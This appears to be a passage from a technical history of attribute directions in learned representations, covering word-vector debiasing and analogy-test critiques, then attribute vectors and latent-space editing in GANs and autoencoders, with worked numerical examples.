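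| Test | Google News | Neutralized | GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy of a classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias, for professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

In the clustering test, an algorithm divided the 1,000 most biased words into two groups using only their positions, not their labels. Random grouping would match the labels about 50% of the time. The classifier learned from the labels of 1,000 words and predicted those of 4,000 others. The last test counted the male-biased words among each profession's nearest neighbours. *Nurse* no longer lay closer to *she* than to *he*, but it still lay near *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*.

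Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three association tests comparing how close male and female first names are to words for careers and family, mathematics and the arts, or science and the arts. All three associations remained statistically significant in both edited sets. The weakest, for science and the arts in the neutralized vectors, had a p-value of 0.0467.

Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it. Removing a small component from two neutral words leaves most of their similarity intact, so the groups stay together. A program that screens CVs could therefore learn to favour one gender without using any explicitly gendered word. Gonen and Goldberg did not test such a program, and their clusters and classifier used the most biased words, which are the easiest to sort. But their results do show that neutralizing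 did not make the vectors neutral.

In the simplest model of Korchinski and colleagues, attributes act independently, so deleting an attribute's axis would delete the attribute. But stereotypes are correlations between attributes, such as being female and caring for others, and a correlation leaves traces on several axes.

One possible response is to delete more directions, which the formulas of Bolukbasi and colleagues allow. Another is adversarial training, in which one network changes the vectors while a second tries to recover the unwanted property. Zhang and colleagues had tried this in 2018 using the same definition of bias. Gonen and Goldberg expected it to have the same weakness but did not test it. *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (2021) returned to the adversarial approach after Gonen and Goldberg's criticism.

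Adding a direction and deleting it are different tests. Adding a direction can reliably push a word towards *female* even if that direction holds only part of what the vectors encode about gender, and deleting it would leave the rest in place.

### The rule that hides the question's own words

Other researchers doubted the analogies themselves, because the search skips the question's own words. A small change to the earlier invented example shows why this matters. Let *king* be (4, 1), *man* (1, 1), *queen* (4, 3.2) and *woman* (1, 1.2). Then

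king − man + woman = (4, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 1.2) = (4, 1.2).

*King* is the nearest word to the result, at a distance of 0.2, while *queen* is 2 away. The search returns *queen* only because the rule excludes *king*.

Real word vectors also tend to return one of the input words when the rule excluding them as answers is lifted. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, lifted it for word2vec vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia. In questions of the form *king* − *man* + *woman*, the word nearest the result was the one in the position of *king* 93% of the time and the one in the position of *woman* another 5%. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, lifted the rule for the Google News vectors, and accuracy on the standard test fell from 74% to 21%.

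The rule distorts results most when the right answer is a word in the question. With unbiased vectors, the answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" should be *doctor*, which the rule excludes. Nissim and colleagues found that the standard search returned *gynecologist*, or *nurse* when they replaced *man* and *woman* with *he* and *she*. Without the rule, it returned *doctor* both times. For the analogy in the title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper, it returned *computer programmer* instead of *homemaker*. Bolukbasi and colleagues had mentioned the rule in an appendix, but Nissim and colleagues believed that few people who repeated the examples knew of it.

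Bolukbasi and colleagues' pair-finding program leaves researchers less room to choose a loaded question, but its answers depend on two settings: the vocabulary size and the maximum distance allowed between paired words. Nissim and colleagues varied both settings for the question about the doctor and got *doctors*, *nurse*, *midwife*, *gynecologist*, *nurse midwife* or *woman*, depending on the values they chose.

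Researchers could also mistakenly find the bias they expected. In 2019, Manzini and colleagues reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Nissim and colleagues discovered that the query had been reversed, and Manzini's team confirmed this. The vectors had actually produced "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police".

Nissim and colleagues stress that none of this makes the vectors unbiased. The positions of occupations along *she* − *he* and Gonen and Goldberg's clusters do not depend on the rule. The criticism therefore rules out the analogies, which are the most quotable evidence of bias, but does not affect this better evidence.

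### Why the nearest word is usually *king*

In the invented example, the step from *man* to *woman* has the right direction but is too short. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) found that the usual problem is direction rather than length. In the Google News vectors, the steps between related words are about as long as the word vectors themselves, but they point in different directions.

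The algebra is short. Let all vectors have length one, and write s for *woman* − *man* and t for *queen* − *king*. The sum *king* + s is more similar to *queen* than to *king* if (king + s) · t is positive. Because the vectors have length one, king · t equals −‖t‖²/2, so the condition is

s · t > ‖t‖² / 2.

If s and t are equally long, the cosine between them must be greater than 0.5 (an angle of less than 60 degrees) for the result to be closer to the target word than to *king*. Fournier and colleagues measured average cosines of about 0.3 for grammatical endings and 0.2 or less for other kinds of relation, so *king* is usually closer.

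The standard test can still give the right answer when the step from *man* to *woman* is unrelated to the step from *king* to *queen*. With a third number added to the example, *man* could be (1, 1, 0), *woman* (1, 1, 2.2), *king* (4, 1, 0) and *queen* (4, 3.2, 0). The two steps are equally long and at right angles, so neither has any component in the other's direction. Adding the first step to *king* gives (4, 1, 2.2), which is 2.2 from *king* and 3.1 from *queen*. The rule excludes *king*, *man* and *woman*, so the answer is *queen*, simply because *queen* was already close to *king*.

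Linzen measured how often this happens. The standard method was correct on 60% of questions, averaged over 14 types of relation. Ignoring the example pair and returning the nearest neighbour of the third word was correct on about 24%. For plurals, such as *banana* and *bananas*, this shortcut was correct on 70%, and even moving in the opposite direction was correct on 45%. The example pair accounted for more than half of the average accuracy, but its contribution varied greatly between relations.

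Linzen also reversed the questions, which should not affect accuracy if the same step connects every pair. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. For American cities and their states it fell from 69% to 17%, probably because many cities share a state and the steps from those cities to the state cannot all be the same.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used a harder test with 40 relations and about 98,000 questions. Accuracy fell as the distance between the answer and the third word in the question grew. They also tried to get from *marry* to *remarry* using ten example pairs. Only *apply* and *reapply* gave the right answer. *Acquire* and *reacquire* gave *fiancée*, *tell* and *retell* gave *betrothed*, and six pairs gave *marries* or *marrying*. Since the distance from *marry* to *remarry* was the same every time,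 the answers must have varied because the example pairs gave different vectors to add to *marry*.

Rogers and colleagues thought that better training text would not fully solve the problem, because many relations are too loose to have a single answer. If a trout belongs to a river, a lion might belong to a den, a savanna or a zoo. They got much better results than vector arithmetic with LRCos, a method that learns from many examples what the answers have in common. For *queen*, it looks for a word that is close to *king* and belongs to the same class as *woman*, *wife* and *sister*. LRCos also did not need the rule that excludes the question's words.

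### A repaired test

A flawed test can miss regular directions that word vectors do contain, so Fournier and colleagues measured the directions themselves. They first noted that parallel steps alone prove little. If the names of countries lie in one region and the names of capitals in another, the steps from *France* to *Paris* and from *China* to *Beijing* will be roughly parallel, but so will the steps from *France* to *Beijing* and from *China* to *Paris*.

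They solved this by shuffling the pairs. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two steps between correctly matched words are closer to parallel than two steps between mismatched words from the same relation. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The table gives their results for the Google News vectors on the relations that Rogers and colleagues used.

| Type of relation | Example | Standard test | Question's words allowed | Pairing consistency |
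|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical endings | *student*, *students* | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.851 |
| Derived words | *home*, *homeless* | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.679 |
| Facts | *Athens*, *Greece* | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.559 |
| Word meanings | *sofa*, *couch* | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.539 |

Scores on factual analogies were slightly higher without the rule against answering with a word from the question, probably because such a word is sometimes the right answer, as in "snow is to white as sugar is to white".

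All four scores are above chance, so the vectors contain regular directions. These are strong for grammatical endings and weak for facts, even though facts about capitals were among the most famous examples of 2013. For facts, the average cosine between steps was 0.198 with the correct pairs and 0.170 after the pairs were shuffled, so most of the agreement came from the regions where the words lay. The repaired test also ranked sets of vectors differently. Numberbatch, which draws on a database of general knowledge as well as text, did poorly on the standard test but had the highest pairing consistency for all four types.

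### People, language models and the parallelogram

Psychologists meanwhile returned to the parallelogram as a theory of how people think. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) compared it with people's judgements and found it fitted some relations better than others. In *Parallelograms revisited* (2020), the same researchers collected analogies that people had completed in their own words. Similarity between words alone, ignoring the relation, predicted some aspects of the answers better than the parallelogram did.

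In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), Liu, Marjieh and colleagues suspected that people recognize good analogies more easily than they produce them. They gave the 846 problems from the 2020 study to six language models and had 390 people rate the human and model answers on a seven-point scale. On average, raters scored five of the six models higher than humans, by at most 0.18 points. For "diary is to person as crown is to what?", models answered *monarch*, which scored 4.0, while the best human answer, *king*, scored 3.5. The models' advantage came mostly from weak human answers, and it disappeared when the researchers compared only the most common answers from humans and from models.

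The researchers used GloVe vectors to see what distinguished the better answers. Similarity to the third word was still the best overall predictor of which answers people and models gave. But raters tended to prefer the models' answers where these fitted the parallelogram better than the human ones, and greater similarity to the third word slightly reduced that preference. The correlation between an answer's fit and its rating was weak, at 0.16 with the original GloVe vectors and only 0.24 after the researchers retrained them to form better parallelograms.

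The study gives little support to the idea that language models solve analogies by adding vectors. Liu and colleagues measured parallelograms in the activations of four of the models, and these predicted the ratings much less well than GloVe did. A model's answers can form parallelograms in GloVe without forming them in the model's own activations. Good answers to word analogies also don't guarantee a general ability to solve analogies. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) found that children and adults could transfer analogy solving to unfamiliar domains, while the language models they tested could not.

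### The case for directions in 2020

By 2020 there was strong evidence that pairs of related words do not all differ by the same step. Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes*, examined 19 sets of vectors and compared the steps from one word pair to another. The average cosines were only 0.05 to 0.11, so the steps were nearly at right angles.

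They still found useful directions. For each relation, they fitted a hyperplane between the starting words and the answers, and moved along its normal. On the Google News vectors, this method scored 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding the average step scored 0.35. It also scored highest on the other 18 sets. Part of its lead came from an extra classifier that picked out likely answers, but moving along the normal still scored highest without it.

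Averaging, too, can find a direction that hardly shows in any single pair. According to a formula by Fournier and colleagues, if N steps have an average cosine of c with one another, their average cosine with the mean direction is

√(1/N + c(N − 1)/N).

With 50 pairs, this gives 0.56 for grammatical endings (c = 0.295) and 0.14 for unrelated steps (c = 0). So the mean direction represents the relation far better than a typical single pair does, which is a reason to distrust vectors made from one contrast pair.

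These results suggested that many properties have a usable average direction, that its quality varies from one property to another, and that deleting it may leave much of the property behind. The failures of the analogy test were weaker evidence against steering. The test fixes the coefficient at 1 and requires the result to land closer to one word than to any other in the vocabulary, while someone who steers a network can choose a larger coefficient and only needs the output to change in the intended way. In the example with the short step, α = 11 takes *king* exactly to *queen*, since (4, 1) + 11 × (0, 0.2) = (4, 3.2), but no coefficient does so in the example with steps at right angles. Word lists could not show which of the two examples a working network resembles.

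## Attribute vectors in image models, 2015 to 2017

Image researchers adopted the arithmetic of *king* − *man* + *woman* in 2015. An image generator can produce a picture from any latent vector, so researchers could see the result of an addition instead of searching for the nearest word.

### From a latent vector to an image

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the two networks of a GAN to counterfeiters and police. The generator G turns a latent vector z of random numbers into an image. The discriminator D receives either a real image x or a generated one, and computes the probability that it is real. Training alternates between the two networks, and both work on the same quantity:

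average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

Each update to the discriminator raises this sum, and each update to the generator lowers it. If the discriminator gives a real photograph a 0.9 probability of being real and a fake one 0.2, the sum is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the fakes improve until the discriminator can do no better than give every image a probability of 0.5, the sum falls to about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest value the generator can reach against an ideal discriminator, and that it does so only when its images have the same distribution as the real ones.

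A GAN runs in one direction, from latent vector to image. The generator starts from random numbers and learns about real images only through the discriminator's output, so training never matches a given photograph to a latent vector. Goodfellow and colleagues mentioned that one could train an extra network for the other direction. Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Learning*, and Dumoulin and colleagues independently built such a network, called an encoder, by training the discriminator to classify pairs of an image and a latent vector. In practice the encoder only roughly reversed the generator.

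A variational autoencoder has an encoder from the start. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, trained two networks together, an encoder that compresses an image into a latent vector and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. For each number in the latent vector, the encoder computes a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives

z = μ + σε

where ε is a fresh random number from the standard bell curve. Training minimizes

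reconstruction error + ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

The sum runs over the numbers in the latent vector. It is zero when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1, and it grows as they move away from those values. Rebuilding an image is easiest if its latent vector lies far from all the others, but the second term penalizes that and keeps the vectors together in one cloud around zero. As a result, a point between two encoded images usually decodes to something that also looks like an image. However, the images tended to be blurry.

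With an autoencoder, one can edit a photograph of a real person by encoding it, adding a vector and decoding the result. One can also compute the vector from the average encodings of thousands of labelled photographs. A plain GAN has no encoder, so one has to look through generated images for suitable examples.

### Arithmetic on generated faces

Radford and colleagues had only a plain GAN. They trained it on about 350,000 faces cropped from web images, picked out generated faces that showed what they wanted, and computed

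smiling woman − neutral woman + neutral man

The generator turned the resulting vector into a smiling man. Adding a little random noise to the vector gave eight more pictures in the same style, so the result didn't depend on one exact vector. When the researchers did the same arithmetic on pixels, they got a noisy overlap of several faces because the eyes and mouths did not line up.

Each term in the sum was an average of three latent vectors, because single examples gave unstable results. A latent vector determines the whole picture, so a single example adds its hair, lighting and background to the sum along with the smile. If these accidental features are unrelated across the three examples, averaging shrinks them to 1/√3, or about 58%, of their usual size, while the features that the examples share keep their full size.

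Radford and colleagues also made a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and faces looking right. By adding fractions of it to randomly generated faces, they could rotate the heads step by step. This is better evidence for steering than the smiling man, because it tests one vector on many faces. They describe the effect as reliable but do not report how many faces they tried or how many turned correctly.

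### Attribute vectors from labelled photographs

Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, combined an autoencoder with a GAN to get a model that had an encoder and also produced sharp images. An ordinary autoencoder measures its reconstruction error pixel by pixel, so shifting a picture slightly to one side counts as a large error, although a person would hardly notice the shift. Larsen and colleagues instead ran the original and the reconstruction through the GAN's discriminator and compared the activations at one of its layers. Their decoder was also the GAN's generator, so training against the discriminator also made its images more realistic.

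The researchers trained the model on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as *eyeglasses*, *bangs* and *pale skin*, which were not used in training. After training, the researchers encoded all the images and calculated an attribute vector for each label by taking the average latent vector of the images with the attribute and subtracting the average of those without it. They then added these vectors to the latent vectors of other photographs and decoded the sums.

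The added bangs matched the colour and texture of each person's own hair, so the decoder must have combined the new attribute with the rest of the latent vector rather than pasting the same pixels onto every face. But the vectors also added unwanted traits. Being male and having a moustache appeared together in the edited faces because they are correlated in CelebA. Larsen and colleagues warned that a difference of averages would have trouble with any closely correlated attributes, such as heavy makeup and lipstick.

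### White's corrected smile vector

Tom White, who taught at a school of design in New Zealand, ran into this problem in public. He had set up an online service that automatically added smiles to pictures or removed them, and people's gender visibly changed along with the smile. When the service removed a smile, the face also became more masculine. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, traced this to the make-up of CelebA:

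| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% | 48% |
| Not smiling | 25% | 27% | 52% |

About 40% of the men smile and 53% of the women. (White's text gives 42% and 58%, but those are the shares of men and women in the data.) The effect on the smile vector follows from the table if smiling and being male each add a fixed vector, s and m, to a face's latent vector. Men make up 17/48, or 35%, of the smiling faces and 25/52, or 48%, of the others. The difference of averages is then

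(s + 0.35m) − 0.48m = s − 0.13m

Subtracting this vector removes the smile and adds 0.13m, a small dose of masculinity.

White corrected the vector by repeating images from the smaller groups until the data were balanced. With all four groups the same size, men make up half of the smiling faces and half of the non-smiling faces, so the difference becomes (s + 0.5m) − 0.5m = s. In White's examples, removing a smile with the new vector no longer changes the person's apparent gender. The generative model stayed the same, since only the averages needed to be recalculated.

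Balancing also works on real correlations, such as people's tendency to open their mouths when they smile for photographs. In CelebA, 75% of smiling people have their mouths open, compared with 23% of the others, so the plain smile vector includes about half of the change from a closed mouth to an open one. White balanced the two attributes and obtained separate vectors for smiling and for opening the mouth, which could produce a broad smile with closed lips. Balancing repeats existing photographs, so it would not have worked if the two traits had always occurred together, but 12% of the photographs showed a smile with a closed mouth.

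Balancing works only for traits that someone has labelled. White tried to sharpen the blurry output of an autoencoder by subtracting the vector for CelebA's *blurry* attribute, but the pictures also became brighter. He concluded that people had been more likely to label dark photographs as blurry. CelebA has no label for brightness, so he took a large set of training images, blurred copies of them with a filter, encoded both sets and subtracted one average from the other. Each image differed from its copy only in blur, so other traits cancelled out, and the resulting vector sharpened the pictures without brightening them. These are in effect contrast pairs, and using them doesn't require knowing in advance which traits might interfere. It does require a way to change only one property of an image, which is easy for blur but hard for a smile.

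### Moving along a sphere

White also objected to the straight lines that researchers drew between latent vectors to blend one image into another. Suppose a latent vector has 100 numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squares of the numbers average 1, so the squared length is close to 100 and the length is close to 10, with a standard deviation of less than 1. The point halfway between two such vectors is their average, and averaging two independent numbers halves the variance. The squared length there is therefore about 50 and the length about 7. The generator would almost never have received a vector that short during training.

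White's remedy was to move along an arc, using a formula from computer animation called spherical linear interpolation, or slerp:

slerp(a, b, t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] a + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] b

Here θ is the angle between a and b, and t runs from 0 to 1. *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (2022) explains that two random vectors with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles and nearly equal in length. For θ = 90° and t = ½, both fractions are 0.71, compared with 0.5 on the straight line, so the midpoint again has length 10.

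White's evidence is a set of image sequences made with the same type of generator that Radford and colleagues used. Images midway along the straight path look weaker than those midway along the arc. The harm can't have been severe, because Radford and colleagues had blended random bedroom images and found every image along the way plausible. Slerp is still in use. *Sphere Encoder 2* (2026), for instance, uses it to blend one class of object into another.

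The argument about length also applies to vector arithmetic. If a, b and c are unrelated random vectors of length 10, then a − b + c has a length of about 17. If each is instead the average of three unrelated samples of that length, the result has a length of about 10. This may be another reason why Radford and colleagues needed averages, although samples that share a concept are not entirely unrelated. *Selective Steering* (2026) addresses a similar concern in language models by keeping the length of the activations constant during steering.

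### Deep Feature Interpolation

In these three papers, the vector changes the input to a generator or decoder. *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes* (Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues, 2016) instead added a vector to the activations of VGG-19, a network trained to recognize objects in photographs, and used no image generator. *Deep Manifold Traversal* (2015), by an overlapping group, had already edited images through such activations, but its method needed more memory as the set of example images grew.

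Their reasoning began with how a classifier ends. Its last layer can only separate classes with flat boundaries, so the earlier layers have to rearrange the images until flat boundaries suffice. If faces with beards and faces without them lie on opposite sides of such a boundary, a step in a straight line should lead from one side to the other. To add a beard to a photograph x, the method takes four steps:

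1. Choose 100 photographs of bearded men and 100 of beardless men, all as similar as possible to the man in x.
2. Run them through VGG-19, record the activations at three of its middle and later layers, and subtract the beardless average from the bearded one. This gives the attribute vector w.
3. Run x through the same layers to get its activations φ(x), and add the vector: φ(x) + αw.
4. Search for an image z whose own activations match the sum.

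The last step is necessary because a classifier cannot run backwards. The search adjusts the pixels little by little to minimize

½ ‖φ(x) + αw − φ(z)‖² + λR(z)

where R(z) penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and λ, set to 0.001, controls how much that penalty counts. This took 20 seconds for an image of 200 by 200 pixels and five minutes for one of 1280 by 960.

The quality of the edit depended on the number of example photographs chosen in the first step. With too few, the new pixels did not fit the rest of the face. With too many, the group included faces turned both left and right, and the edited face got a nose with two tips, because the average of a mixed group can describe something that does not exist. Choosing new examples for every photograph avoids this, but w then changes from one photograph to the next, so the good results are weaker evidence on whether a single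 direction for beards works on all faces.

The photographs also had to be aligned, because each activation in these layers responds to one region of the image. If moustaches appeared in different places, no fixed set of activations would represent a moustache. For the same reason, the method could not rotate an object, whereas Radford and colleagues' latent vector could rotate heads.

Upchurch and colleagues were surprised that a classifier's activations worked as well for editing images as an autoencoder's latent space. They suggested that the variety of the training images mattered. In early experiments, VGG-19, which was trained on a thousand kinds of object, worked better for editing faces than a similar network trained only on faces.

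### The resemblance to activation steering

Of the image methods from these years, this method is closest to what Turner and colleagues did with language models in 2023. Both groups took a network trained for purposes other than editing or steering and, without changing its weights, added a scaled difference of recorded activations to the activations for a new input.

The two methods differ in what they do after adding the vector. Let e again stand for the layers before the edit and g for the layers after it. Turner and colleagues let the model continue from the altered activations, so its output becomes g(e(x) + αv). Upchurch and colleagues looked for a new input z such that e(z) ≈ e(x) + αv, and this z is the changed photograph. They did not use g, and they left out VGG-19's large final layers to save memory. The paper reports no experiment that ran the remaining layers on the altered activations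 to see whether the added vector also changed the classifier's answer.

Going through pixels can also lose part of the intended change. VGG-19 replaces negative activations with zero, so no image can exactly match a sum that contains negative numbers, and the search can only find the closest possible match. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) measured a loss of this kind in a recent vision method. Steering many internal features at once had the largest effect on the activations, but much of it disappeared once the researchers reconstructed an image. In the same comparison, steering with the difference between the averages for images that activated a feature strongly and images that activated it weakly had almost no effect even before reconstruction, and it changed the intended feature hardly more than the others.

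### How well the edits worked

Upchurch and colleagues' paper is the only one of the four in which outside judges rated the edits. The researchers used both Deep Feature Interpolation, their own method, and Larsen and colleagues' model to make six changes, such as adding glasses or a smile, to 38 photographs. Then 136 online workers, who did not know which method had made each picture, chose the one that best showed the attribute while keeping the person recognizable. They preferred Deep Feature Interpolation by 12 to 1 overall, with ratios ranging from 4.6 to 1 for making someone older to 38 to 1 for adding glasses.

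This is a large margin, but all 38 photographs showed men, because the dataset had too few women. The vote also covered both success and side effects in one question. Upchurch and colleagues report that Larsen and colleagues' model often produced the right attribute but lost the person's identity. An autoencoder loses some detail whenever it compresses and rebuilds a face, even without an attribute vector, so the vote doesn't show that the model's attribute vectors were worse.

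White used the dot product of a face's latent vector and an attribute vector to guess whether the face had the attribute. Over 40 attributes, the guesses were right 86% of the time with an autoencoder and 84% with a GAN that had an encoder, compared with 87% for the best system trained for the task. These averages overstate how well the method works, because always answering no scores well on rare attributes. For smiling, where always answering no would score about 52%, the autoencoder reached 87% but the GAN only 68%. The test also measures only detection in existing faces, and a vector that detects smiles well may still change other things when someone adds it.

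The rest of the evidence consists of pictures, which some researchers chose carefully. White built one series of examples from the first three images of a standard test set, and Upchurch and colleagues illustrated their comparison with random test photographs. But a page of faces cannot show how often an edit fails, and readers are likely to notice a new smile before an unintended change, such as a slightly different jaw.

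Larsen and colleagues trained a separate network to predict a face's attributes from its picture, and used it to score generators that received the desired attributes as an extra input. Running this network on faces before and after adding the glasses vector would have shown how often glasses appeared and what else changed, but they did not report doing this. Researchers began measuring directions systematically in this way a few years later.

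## Finding and testing directions in GANs, 2018 to 2021

From about 2019, researchers who edited images through latent vectors relied less on hand-picked examples. They generated thousands of images, added a direction to each latent vector, and used a second network to measure what had changed. The measurements showed how much a direction could change an image, what it changed besides the intended attribute, and when moving the latent vector in a straight line worked poorly.

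### Learning a direction from edited copies

Some edits are easy to program. Cropping a picture and enlarging the crop, for example, zooms in on it. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "Steerability" of Generative Adversarial Networks*, used such edited copies as targets. They searched for the vector w that minimizes

average of ‖G(z + αw) − edit(G(z), α)‖²

Here edit(G(z), α) is the generated image G(z) after a program has zoomed, shifted, rotated or recoloured it by an amount α. The average runs over random values of z and α, and the generator's weights stay fixed. The program makes the targets, so nobody has to label anything. The comparison ignored any part of the target that a shift left blank, so the generator had to fill it in. It put sky above a daisy that moved down and grass below one that moved up.

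Most of the experiments used BigGAN, which makes images in any of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A single w applied to all the categories, but its effect varied between them. A vector for redness recoloured a jellyfish but left a goldfinch yellow. Another colour vector turned red sports cars blue but could not recolour fire engines. The zoom vector enlarged a Persian cat up to a point, beyond which larger coefficients had no further effect.

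Jahanian and colleagues suspected that the limits came from the training photographs, in which nearly all fire engines are red. To test this, they measured how far an edit could move each category k:

Δμₖ = μₖ(+α*) − μₖ(−α*)

For zoom, μₖ(α) is the average share of the image that the object fills after a step of α, as measured by an object detector. The step α* is large enough to have a clear effect but small enough to keep the images fairly realistic. If laptops filled 70% of the image after zooming in and 20% after zooming out, Δμ would be 0.5. The researchers compared Δμ with the standard deviation of the same property in the training photographs. Robins are about the same size in most of these photographs, while laptops vary widely, and the zoom vector changed the size of laptops more.

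Across 100 categories, the correlation between variety in the photographs and the reach of the edit was 0.59 for brightness, 0.39 for vertical shifts, 0.37 for zoom and 0.28 for horizontal shifts. These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but variety accounts for only about a third of the differences between categories in brightness and less than a tenth in horizontal shifts. An experiment with a small generator of handwritten digits gives better evidence that variety affects reach. When the researchers added edited copies of the digits to the training data, the vectors came closer to their targets, and training the generator and w together brought them closer still. Neither method worked for a generator of small colour photographs.

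### A classifier's boundary as a direction

The method of edited copies does not work for age, because no simple program can make a face older. Shen and colleagues instead used the direction perpendicular to a classifier's boundary. They trained a network on the CelebA labels to score faces for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses, and applied it to 500,000 faces from PGGAN, a generator of large, detailed portraits. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces. They then fitted a flat boundary between the two groups, using 70% of their latent vectors.

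On the remaining 6,000 clear cases, the boundaries' accuracy ranged from 95.6% for glasses to 100% for pose. On the other 480,000 faces, many of them ambiguous, it ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. A flat boundary therefore separates the extremes almost perfectly and ordinary faces less well, although some of the errors may come from the scores rather than the boundary.

The geometry also explains why large edits fail. If the normal n has length one, the distance n · z from the boundary to a random latent vector z follows the standard bell curve. Fewer than one vector in a million lies more than 5 units away. An edit that moves a vector well beyond this distance gives the generator an input unlike those it received in training.

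To describe side effects, Shen and colleagues assumed that each attribute's score rises in proportion to the distance from its boundary:

scoreⱼ = λⱼ (nⱼ · z)

Adding αnᵢ to z then changes the score of attribute j by αλⱼ(nᵢ · nⱼ). The edit has no effect on j if the two normals are at right angles, and a larger effect the closer they are to parallel. The cosine between normals was 0.52 for gender and glasses, 0.49 for gender and age, and 0.38 for age and glasses. The normals for pose and smile were nearly at right angles to the others. The attributes had similar correlations in the generated faces, at 0.47, 0.42 and 0.35 for the same pairs. As with White's smile vector, the cause is the training photographs, in which older men wear glasses more often than other people do.

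The remedy is to remove from one direction its component along the other:

n₁ − (n₁ · n₂)n₂

Let n₁ = (0.8, 0.6) be the direction for age and n₂ = (0, 1) the direction for gender. Their dot product is 0.6, so the new direction is

(0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0).

A face with the latent vector (1, 2) is at distance 2 from the gender boundary. Adding n₁ gives (1.8, 2.6) and raises this distance to 2.6, while adding the new direction, (0.8, 0), gives (1.8, 2) and leaves it unchanged. However, adding n₁ moves the face by 1 relative to the age boundary, and adding the new direction moves it by only 0.64, so the same amount of ageing takes a longer step. This is the formula that neutralized word vectors, applied here to the direction of the edit instead of to the items themselves.

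### Measuring side effects

In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) checked the directions by scoring 2,000 faces before and after each edit. The table gives the average change in each score for PGGAN. A higher gender score means a more masculine face.

| Direction added | Gender | Age | Glasses | Smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Age | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
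| Glasses | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Smile | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.60 |

The smile direction changed almost nothing else. The glasses direction changed gender more than it changed glasses.

Adding glasses raised a face's age score by 0.19, while ageing a face raised its glasses score by only 0.08, even though the cosine between the two directions is 0.38 both ways. The proportional model accounts for the difference. A step along the age direction raises the age score by 0.50, so an equal step along the glasses direction should raise it by 0.38 × 0.50 = 0.19, which matches the measured value. For the effect of ageing on glasses, the model predicts 0.38 × 0.24 = 0.09. It is less accurate for the effect of glasses on gender, predicting 0.31 instead of 0.37.

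The same network supplied the labels for finding the directions and scored the results. If it had learned from CelebA to associate glasses with masculinity, its scores would show a change in gender where a person might see none. Scores from judges not involved in finding the directions would have been stronger evidence.

The evidence for projection is mainly example pictures, in which making a woman look older no longer turns her into a man. Projection worked less well on other generators. StyleGAN, a later face generator, first converts z into another vector, w, and builds the image from that. In the space of w, the normals for different attributes are almost at right angles, so projection changes them very little. But a step along the age direction there can still add glasses. Shen and colleagues concluded that StyleGAN had learned an age direction that already included glasses. Right angles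 between two directions therefore do not guarantee that each changes only one attribute. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Transformations via NeuralODEs for GAN-based Image Editing*, could not get competitive results from projected directions on photographs of faces and landscapes, so they used the unprojected ones.

### Directions without labels

A classifier can find a direction only for an attribute that someone has thought of and labelled. Several groups looked for directions first and named them afterwards.

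In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) used principal component analysis to look for the directions of greatest variation. A GAN samples z with the same spread in every direction, so analysing z itself would be useless. StyleGAN's w has a less even spread, so they converted many random values of z into w and analysed those. BigGAN has no w, so they analysed the first layer's activations and worked out which changes to z produced each component.

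In a StyleGAN trained on portraits, the largest components controlled features such as gender and the angle of the head, often together. One of them turned the head and also changed the person's apparent gender. StyleGAN feeds w into every layer, so the researchers could apply a component to only some layers. Applying this one to just the first three turned the head with fewer other changes.

Other side effects remained after this treatment. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. Some vectors had little effect on certain images. The wrinkle vector aged adults but hardly changed children, and the lipstick vector did little to male faces. Steering relies on a vector having the same effect on every image, but here the effect must have depended on how the generator combined the vector with the rest of w.

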